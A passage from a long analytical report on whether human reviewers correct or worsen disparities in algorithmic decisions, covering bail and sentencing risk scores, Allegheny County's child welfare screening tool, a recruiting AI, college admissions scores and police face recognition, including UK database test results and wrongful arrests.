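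A third study, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the effect may be absent in some groups of reviewers. In another study that Gaudeul and colleagues cite, police officers did follow AI advice selectively, depending on whether it matched their professional intuition.

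### The same risk score, read differently by race

Ben Green, whose later survey of oversight policies found little support for them, studied risk scores with the computer scientist Yiling Chen in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked online participants to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Some participants saw only a description of the defendant, and others also saw a risk score from a model trained on US Department of Justice data. All participants earned more for accurate predictions.

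Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people who saw the scores predicted more accurately than people who did not, and produced fewer false positives for both Black and white defendants. They were still less accurate than the model alone. But seeing a score also led them towards higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

The weighted average from the discussion of radiologists shows how this can happen. Suppose a participant's own estimate is 40% for both a Black and a white defendant, and the model's score is 50% for both. If the participant moves 60% of the way to the score for the Black defendant and 40% of the way for the white one, the final estimates are 46% and 44%. If the score is instead 30% for both, and the participant moves 40% of the way to it for the Black defendant and 60% for the white one, the final estimates are 36% and 34%. In both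 cases the participant started with equal estimates and received equal scores but rated the Black defendant as more dangerous, which an audit of the model would not detect.

Risk scores can also change how much people care about risk. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a talk on this work, reports that participants in bail and lending experiments became more risk-averse when they saw the scores. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that officials have to balance risk against other goals, as when a judge weighs the danger of releasing someone against that person's liberty. More accurate predictions may fail to improve decisions if they lead people to give the other goals less weight.

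Greater caution can widen a disparity even if reviewers apply it equally. Suppose risk scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 and means of 45 and 35. A judge who detains everyone above 60 detains 16% of the higher-scoring group and 5% of the other. If seeing the scores makes the judge cautious enough to detain everyone above 50, the rates rise to 37% and 16%, and the gap grows from 11 percentage points to 21. When the higher scores partly reflect heavier policing, much of that increase falls on people whose risk the system has overstated.

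Green and Chen's participants were lay people making predictions about strangers, and they didn't have to answer to a courtroom, colleagues or the public. Judges answer to all three, and they often override risk scores.

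## What happened when professionals could override real systems

Judges in Kentucky made bail decisions more racially unequal when they overrode a risk tool. A bail reform there set a default recommendation based on each defendant's risk score. Alex Albright found that judges replaced the default with harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

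Field studies can compare the results of overrides with what the system would have decided alone and with what professionals decided without it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) cites Albright's finding that the racial gap in Kentucky was wider than the tool's recommendations alone would have produced, and wider than it had been under judges alone before the reform.

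*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives two reasons from Albright's work. Judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which can widen a statewide gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants. One judge hears the cases of 80 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black ones, and follows the recommendation 90% of the time for both groups. Another judge hears the rest and follows it 60% of the time for both groups. Overall, 84 white defendants and 66 Black defendants go free, but an auditor who checked each judge separately would find no disparity.

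Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but they used their discretion largely to preserve their existing leniency towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. They also used the scores less over time, and the tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers expected.

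Whether that leniency was a failure depends on what sentencing is for. A judge may consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old while accepting that the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. The leniency may also have affected racial disparities because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. But this age difference alone does not show that the racial gap in Virginia narrowed.

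Judges may also accept some kinds of mistake more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. If a system's harsh mistakes fell mainly on one group, judges who responded this way would correct some of the disparity.

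Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health into a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that someone will report the child again or that the county will remove the child from home. Workers see the highest score of any child in the report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to.

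For more than a year, faulty database queries filled in zeros for some records, and some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones, using 11,802 reports in which workers could choose whether to investigate.

Workers often made the right decision when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations mostly supported these choices. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

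The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers and supervisors investigated 66% of all children whose displayed score made investigation the default, and 57% of those given that default by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with the same main title, found only 41 reports with a mistaken default. There is slight evidence that some of these defaults led to unnecessary investigations, but the sample is too small to be sure.

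The fault was not random, which makes it harder to say what workers noticed. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case, so families with wrong scores probably differed from the rest. Workers could hear the caller's account and open the original records, and may have judged from these that a family was at risk without ever realising that the score was wrong. Their judgement protected children from the fault whether or not they noticed it.

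The conditions of this test were also favourable to human review. Workers could find the missing history by checking another record, and only 10% of scores were off by more than five points. If a tool consistently scored one group too high because that group was reported or policed more heavily, workers would have no correct record to check against.

### The tool's racial gap and the workers' own

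Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool's scores alone. They assumed that the county would then have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, which it labels as high risk. Under that rule, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children between August 2016 and May 2018. Workers using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, so the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 20.

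After the researchers wrote the paper, the county supplied better data. The original records sometimes listed one child as several, and the researchers had not identified active cases as the county recommended. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table compares their gaps with those from the original analysis and from Fogliato and colleagues, who counted reports instead of children and compared reports involving at least one Black child with all other reports.

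| Analysis | Tool alone | Workers with the tool | Workers before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 20 points | 9 points | 11.3 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 17.9 points | 7.1 points | 7.8 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 15 points | 9 points | 9 points |

All three analyses found a much narrower gap than the tool alone would have produced. But the corrected data and Fogliato's analysis show little or no improvement over workers' decisions before they had the tool. The workers mostly kept the tool from adding to the existing disparity.

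The figures for the tool alone assume a hypothetical policy of using a score cut-off to decide which children to investigate. In the corrected data, a cut-off of 15 would have meant investigating 59% of the Black and white children combined, whereas workers investigated 47%. The larger number of investigations could explain part of the difference between the tool's racial gap and the workers'. Fogliato and colleagues chose a cut-off that kept the total number of investigations the same and still found a gap of 15 points for the tool, compared with 9 for the workers.

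How workers narrowed the gap is less obvious. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. Most said the tool scored families with a long history of public services too high and families who used private ones too low. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with many earlier reports. The caseworker recommended against an investigation because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would serve no purpose. Five caseworkers also said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported.

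These accounts are plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the county had replaced the first version of the tool by then. The researchers also showed participants figures on racial disparities before asking how they made fair decisions, which could have encouraged them to give explanations that fitted the figures.

The pattern of overrides suggests a simpler explanation. The totals in Cheng's paper imply that workers reversed 31% of the tool's decisions to investigate for Black children and 35% for white children. They reversed 45% of its decisions not to investigate for Black children and 40% for white children. If avoiding an investigation counts as favourable, their overrides were slightly less favourable to Black families. Had they applied the rates for white children to both groups, the gap would have been about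 5 points instead of 9.

The gap narrowed because workers often disagreed with the tool. As the override formula showed, even-handed reversals reduce any disparity in a system's decisions. Workers may have had good reasons to investigate more of the Black children, who more often had scores at the very top of the range. Fogliato and colleagues also found no sign that workers followed the scores differently by race, and they attribute the smaller gap to other information that workers used.

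None of this shows that workers chose the right children to investigate. Equal rates of investigation could leave some children unprotected if one group faces more danger, and outcomes are hard to compare because an investigation affects what happens next. The original analysis found the tool more accurate than the workers (51.0% versus 46.5%), but with corrected data the workers were more accurate (50.4% versus 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

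### A randomised trial in child protection

Researchers who compare outcomes before and after a tool is introduced can mistake other changes for its effect. Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided this problem in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, a randomised trial in another US county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score that predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years.

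The teams could ignore the score, but consulted it in at least 73% of decisions where it was available. The overall rate of investigation did not change. Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, which suggests the teams sent investigators to families who needed them more.

Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children, even after the researchers accounted for differences in risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Using the tool seems to have corrected the teams' judgment in this case, perhaps because a low score gave them a reason to question a first impression.

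Black children made up only 4% of the sample, fewer than 200 across both groups, so the result needs repeating in a county with more of them. The trial used random assignment to compare teams with and without the tool, but the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone. To compare human review with the tool alone, Grimon and Mills relied on simulations, from which they estimate that using only the tool would have led to investigations of disproportionate numbers of Hispanic and low-income children.

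### Recruiters and the AI's candidate list

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), the reviewers were recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a recruiter chooses people to contact from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, an AI system has offered a list of 100 candidates before the recruiter starts searching. Recruiters can use this list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by hand. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

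Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, counting everyone whose CV was available at the time. To estimate what the AI would have done alone, they took its top candidates for each job, matching the number the recruiter had contacted.

| Candidates | Jobs | Female-to-male selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all jobs | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| AI's top candidates, where recruiters used the list | 37,070 | 0.710 |
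| People whom recruiters contacted from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| People whom recruiters found in later searches | 37,070 | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted in the combined process | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted through manual search alone | 21,695 | 0.813 |

The most useful comparison is between 0.710 and 0.791, because both figures come from the same jobs. Recruiters who reviewed the AI's list chose a more balanced group than its top candidates. Some of this improvement may not have come from recruiters correcting the AI. The AI's highest-ranked candidates were more balanced than its full list, so a recruiter could have improved the ratio just by taking a few names from the very top.

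It is less certain that the combined process was better than manual search. Kaya and Bogers report a statistically significant difference of 0.063 between the two, but the averages they give, 0.854 for the combined process and 0.813 for manual search, differ by only 0.041. Searches that followed the AI's list averaged 0.876, which is 0.063 above manual search, so it is unclear which comparison the significance test refers to.

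Recruiters also chose when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. If every job counts equally, the averages imply that the AI's top candidates had a ratio of about 0.68 in the jobs where recruiters skipped the list, compared with 0.710 where they used it. Because the AI drew up its lists before the recruiters did anything, the two sets of jobs already differed by about 0.03, which is most of the combined process's 0.041 advantage.

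The mix of jobs matters because the ratio compares all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their occupation. Suppose 100 women include 80 nurses and 20 electricians, while 100 men include 20 nurses and 80 electricians. If recruiters contact 10% of the nurses and 20% of the electricians of each sex, they contact 12 women and 18 men. The ratio is 0.67 even though recruiters treat women and men equally within each occupation.

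However, occupation does not explain the whole disparity at Jobindex. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. In childcare, for example, 63.7% of the CVs were from women, but the ratio was 0.73. These ratios do not account for differences in qualifications within a category.

The recruiters could not see names, photographs, dates of birth or gender, so they could not directly count the women on their lists. The researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. This is probably not a serious weakness, because in tests the method was almost always right when it produced a result, and the trends were the same among candidates who had stated their gender.

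Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters' closer attention made the choices fairer. On the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.650 among candidates whose summaries recruiters saw to 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened, and to 0.791 among those they contacted. Recruiters may also have wanted more variety, consciously or not, and CVs can contain clues to gender. Or they may have recognised relevant experience that the AI had undervalued. The study did not test these explanations.

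A more balanced selection did not seem to lower the quality of the matches. Jobs with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates. But 71% of the people contacted never replied, and Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee and colleagues tested whether it matters which model's score a reviewer sees. Two equally reasonable models can rate the same person differently, so an applicant's chances could depend on an engineer's arbitrary choice. At a selective US university, the researchers built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. Both used the same method and inputs, but one was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two.

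The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and when the two scores differed, the average gap was about two points. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about the applicant's background.

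Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, seeing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. This could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. The published breakdown gives some of these effects the wrong sign, but correcting them does not produce a consistent pattern.

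The result rules out a large effect on the average applicant, but a small one could still matter. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. An officer who treats scores of 6 and 8 alike may still react to a difference between 2 and 9, but the two models' scores rarely differed that much.

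The experiment also provides little evidence about bias that both models share. If both rate first-generation students two points too low because past admissions officers underrated them, showing one model's score instead of the other's will not reveal the problem. One model did give somewhat higher scores to first-generation students and under-represented minorities, but which score officers saw made no detectable difference to these applicants' admission rates either.

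### Comparing the conditions

The studies give different answers partly because they compare human review with different alternatives.

| Setting | Compared with the system alone | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Racial gap wider | Racial gap wider than before the reform |
| Allegheny County | Racial gap 6 to 11 points narrower | Little or no change |
| Grimon and Mills's trial | Simulations only | Fewer investigations of Black children with low scores |
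| Jobindex | Ratio on the AI's list up from 0.710 to 0.791 | 0.854 compared with 0.813, but for different jobs |
| College admissions | Not tested | Not tested |

The most common explanation for the good results is that reviewers had information the system lacked. Call workers in Allegheny County heard the allegations, and recruiters could open the full CVs. Judges also know things about a defendant that a risk score leaves out, yet in Kentucky the racial gap widened. Extra information lets reviewers correct a system, but it can also give them more reasons to act on their own preferences.

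Experience may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many of the call workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and so knew how to interpret the original records. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions without the tool. If experience explains this difference, the protection could fade as senior staff leave. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and neither study assigned experience at random.

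The rules for overriding also differed. Admissions officers could ignore the score, and nobody advanced or dropped out because of it. In Allegheny County, overriding the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. Among families whose correct score called for an investigation by default, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Kentucky also had a default, but judges departed from it unevenly. A default may make people follow a system more often, but these studies do not show whether it makes their exceptions fairer, because none of them varied only the rule.

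Working in groups is another possible safeguard. Call workers in Allegheny County often discussed difficult cases with colleagues, and at least two people handled each report. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. However, team members were not randomly selected, so larger teams may have differed in other ways.

The effect of explaining the score is also untested. The Allegheny tool showed workers a number without the records behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those records might have exposed the false zeros. But workers who saw them displayed might also have seen no need to open the originals, and would then have missed more of the families whose scores were too low.

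## Face recognition: people checking the machine's matches

The call workers in Allegheny County could open other records if they doubted a score, but a police officer who checks a face recognition match usually starts with the same two photographs the software compared. Police forces still rely on this check to protect people from false matches, which are much more common for some groups than for others.

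Training data may explain part of that difference. In the 2019 US government test of 189 algorithms, many products made more false matches on Asian faces than on white ones, but some products from Asian developers showed no such gap. The testers suggested that the faces in the training data might be the reason, though they did not investigate this. The gaps persist. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, cites research on the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system produced 358 times as many false positives among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

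### From photograph to suspect

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describe how a search works.

1. An officer submits a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera.
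2. The software extracts the features of the face and compares them with the stored photographs, giving each pair a similarity score.
3. It drops every photograph that scores below a cut-off, if the police have set one.
4. It ranks the rest in a candidate list. The laboratory allowed up to 200 candidates in its test, but real lists may be shorter.
5. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again.
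6. The investigating officer looks for other evidence and decides whether to pursue the person.

If the software misses the unknown person's photograph in the database, the police lose a lead. When the database has no photograph of that person, every candidate on the list is the wrong person. The risk of misidentification therefore falls on people whose photographs the police already hold, and most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the unknown person.

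### Why look-alikes are hard to reject

The software puts people on the list because they resemble the suspect. Suppose only one photograph in a million looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful officer. That officer would almost never mistake a random stranger for the suspect. But a database of 19 million photographs would contain about 19 look-alikes, and the software would tend to rank them near the top.

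Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, report that people make mistakes on more than 10% of unfamiliar faces even in ordinary matching tests. They also describe an experiment by David White and colleagues, in which participants compared a probe image with eight candidates chosen by an algorithm. Participants were right less than 70% of the time and often picked the wrong person from the same demographic group.

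People are also worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. An officer with little experience of a minority may therefore be worst at telling apart the faces the software most often confuses. Howard and colleagues add that similar facial features may mislead both people and algorithms, which would make some of the software's mistakes especially hard to spot.

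Poor images make the task harder without making people much less confident. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) tested people on faces of different resolutions, measured by the number of pixels between the pupils. At 10 pixels, participants were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, but their confidence averaged 77%. At 5 pixels, accuracy fell to 35.9%, while confidence fell only to 70.7%.

### The pull of the software's answer

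Howard and colleagues tested whether an earlier decision about two faces changes how people judge them. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person twice. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from different people to same person, with "absolutely certain" at both ends. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

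The analysis left out 33 volunteers who had failed an easy check with celebrities' faces.

| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |

The small differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. The labels mainly changed the response threshold, so volunteers needed less resemblance to accept a match when a pair was labelled "same person". On uncertain pairs, the labels shifted answers by up to a full step on the scale, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". Labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than computers'.

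A police candidate list is closest to the "same person" condition, because it presents every face as a possible match. But the volunteers were untrained and near the end of a long day or half-day of other tests, so the percentages may not apply to police operators.

Reviewers also differ greatly in ability. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared human judgements of similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest on the test. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

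This result implies that weak reviewers will disagree with the software more often, but many of those disagreements will be their own mistakes. Strong reviewers will make fewer mistakes, but they see faces in much the same way as the software and so may be fooled by the same look-alikes. The study measured agreement about similarity, so it cannot show how many false matches either kind of reviewer would catch. Dobolyi argues that employers should measure a reviewer's ability just as they measure a model's.

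### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a still from the shop's video with an old driving licence photograph of him. Police then showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor, who picked him. She had seen the video but not the theft, so the line-up repeated the software's comparison and was not independent evidence. Anyone who resembles a thief closely enough to top a candidate list is also likely to stand out to someone choosing from the same video. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

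Georgia police arrested Randal Reid, who is also Black, on Thanksgiving Day in 2022 for a theft of purses in Louisiana. According to Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI*, police had used face recognition and blurry shop video to obtain the warrants, and Reid spent a week in jail before they realised their mistake. The algorithm missed a mole on his face that a person could have noticed by comparing the pictures.

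The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that such mistakes have mostly affected non-white people. But police also wrongly jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months. The article also describes a store chain where face recognition led staff to confront customers and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years, citing higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

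These cases show that officers and shop staff sometimes fail to stop a false match, but they don't show how often, because nobody has counted the false matches that reviewers rejected or the wrongful arrests that never came to light. Defendants may also struggle to expose a mistake without details of the software. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) mentions *State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey case in which a court made police disclose a system's design so that a defendant could challenge the evidence.

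### A courier whom the software did not recognise

Face recognition can also harm people by failing to match two pictures of the same person. Uber Eats asks couriers for selfies and compares them with their account photo, partly to stop people from sharing accounts. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxford, lost access to his account in 2021 after Uber told him of "continued mismatches". He brought a race discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator and a couriers' union.

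Uber said its checks included "robust human review" and denied that automated face verification was the reason Manjang lost access. The regulator was concerned that he had not known how the process worked and had no effective way to challenge it. Uber paid him a settlement in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software had discriminated or examined what the human reviewers did.

A reviewer in this situation is better placed than a police operator, because the software has not searched millions of photographs for a look-alike and the reviewer can ask for another selfie or speak to the courier. But a "mismatch" label may make the reviewer less willing to accept that the two faces belong to the same person, as the "different people" label did in Howard's experiment.

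### The UK police database test

At the Home Office's request, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that UK police use to search the national database. It photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 custody photographs. The custody photographs were split equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

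In 3,513 searches, the person in the probe image was in the database. Without a cut-off, the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any candidate above the cut-off was a false positive. The table shows how often the software returned the right person in the first set of searches and a false positive in the second.

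| Cut-off | Right person returned, all groups | False positives: Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
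| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a cut-off of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is very imprecise because the rate for white women, 0.1% of roughly 800 searches, is about one search. At a cut-off of 0.75, the numbers are larger and the ratio is 12.

As in *Gender Shades*, splitting the results by only one characteristic would hide much of the problem. At 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for all Black people and 3.8% for all women.

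The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the probe images had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of arrests among the six groups, but would make up 9% of these candidates at a cut-off of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of the candidates. The shares would differ in the real database, which does not hold equal numbers from each group.

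### A safer cut-off, reversed within weeks

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also reduced the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

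That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct results by only about seven percentage points. If real searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads would have been false. But the test used clear photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so a high cut-off may also remove many correct matches from blurry CCTV.

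The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off is in use. The Home Office does say that, at the police's setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower. At those cut-offs, at least a tenth of searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false positive.

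Officials relied on human review to deal with these false positives. The Home Office said that checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer reduced the risk of pursuing the wrong person, and police reissued their training and guidance. But the laboratory had tested only the software and stated that any correction of bias by operators was outside the scope of the test, so officials got no evidence from it about how well the human check worked.

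An invented example shows what that check could achieve. Police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women at a cut-off of 0.75. In each group, 600 of the women sought are in the database. Reviewers accept 72% of correct candidates and 25% of false ones, as Howard's volunteers did when shown the label "same person". For simplicity, only searches for women missing from the database produce false candidates, at most one per search.

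| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates before review | 597 | 593 |
| False candidates before review | 154 | 13 |
| Correct candidates after review | 430 | 427 |
| False candidates after review | 39 | 3 |
| Share of accepted matches that are false | 8% | 0.7% |

The review removes three-quarters of the false candidates in both groups, but also more than a quarter of the correct ones. Searches for Black women still produce 12 times as many false matches as searches for white women. If the other-race effect led reviewers to accept 35% of the false candidates who are Black women, the ratio would rise to about 17. Review alone could remove the disparity only if reviewers were far better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of white women.

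A second reviewer could further reduce the number of false matches accepted, and the EU's AI Act generally requires two people to confirm such a match separately. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, only about 6% of false candidates would pass both. But in the UK procedure, the investigating officer receives a match that an operator has already confirmed, which may influence the officer as the "same person" label influenced Howard's volunteers.

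### Developments since the test

The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complained that the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers had known since October 2024.

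Newer software may do more than reviewers to reduce the disparity. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says its later versions have much less bias. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, and says it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. Trained operators will still make the decisions.

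CaraComp reports that UK police made 291,341 face recognition searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That left reviewers with about 216,000 candidate lists to check. In November 2026, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches from such searches and did too few further checks, and that forces did not always record their use of the software. That month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body to enforce standards.

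### Trained examiners and independent evidence

Defenders of human review can point out that the best reviewers are much better than the average volunteer. NIST (the US standards institute) and its partners found in a 2018 study that trained professionals identified faces significantly better than untrained people. *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification* (2025) reports that forensic examiners also do better on masked faces.

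UNSW (2018), the Australian university that took part in the NIST study, reports that even the professionals' individual accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is close to guessing, to 100%. Combining several examiners' answers improved accuracy, but combining one examiner's answer with the best algorithm's worked best. Unlike in the police procedure, the examiner judged the faces without first seeing the algorithm's answer.

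Practice alone does not seem to produce this skill. White and colleagues found that passport officers who used face recognition software daily were no better than students at checking its candidate lists, while specialist examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The Home Office describes its operators as specially trained, but its summary gives no figures for their accuracy.

The other defence is to require independent evidence before a match can lead to an arrest. This could make up for a weak comparison of faces, but the evidence must not depend on the person's face, or it may repeat the original mistake, as the line-up did in Detroit. Suppose officers check where each suspect was at the time of the crime, and wrongly implicate one innocent person in 20. Of the 39 Black women and three white women whom reviewers wrongly accepted in the earlier example, about two Black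 women and probably no white women would remain under suspicion. Police would still have investigated all 39 innocent Black women.

By November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey. The forces made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, so reviewers and investigators may be stopping most false matches before an arrest. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake. False matches can also harm people who are not arrested. After live face recognition cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, officers in London held him for 30 minutes until he proved who he was. If a force keeps no record of a search, a person who becomes a suspect because of a false match may never find out why, and the force cannot count the mistake.

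## Which changes to the review process help

Without changing the AI system, an organisation can give its reviewers more information about each recommendation, ask them to judge the case before they see the recommendation, train them, or choose which cases they review. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but usually on volunteers, and they often measured accuracy rather than disparities between groups.

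### Explaining the recommendation

Explanations usually show which inputs raised or lowered a score, in the hope that a reviewer who sees an improper reason will reject the recommendation.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 online participants. Each participant read 14 short biographies, with an AI recommendation for each, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations, which wrongly labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlights on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlights on words that predict a person's sex, such as pronouns, "husband" and "dance".

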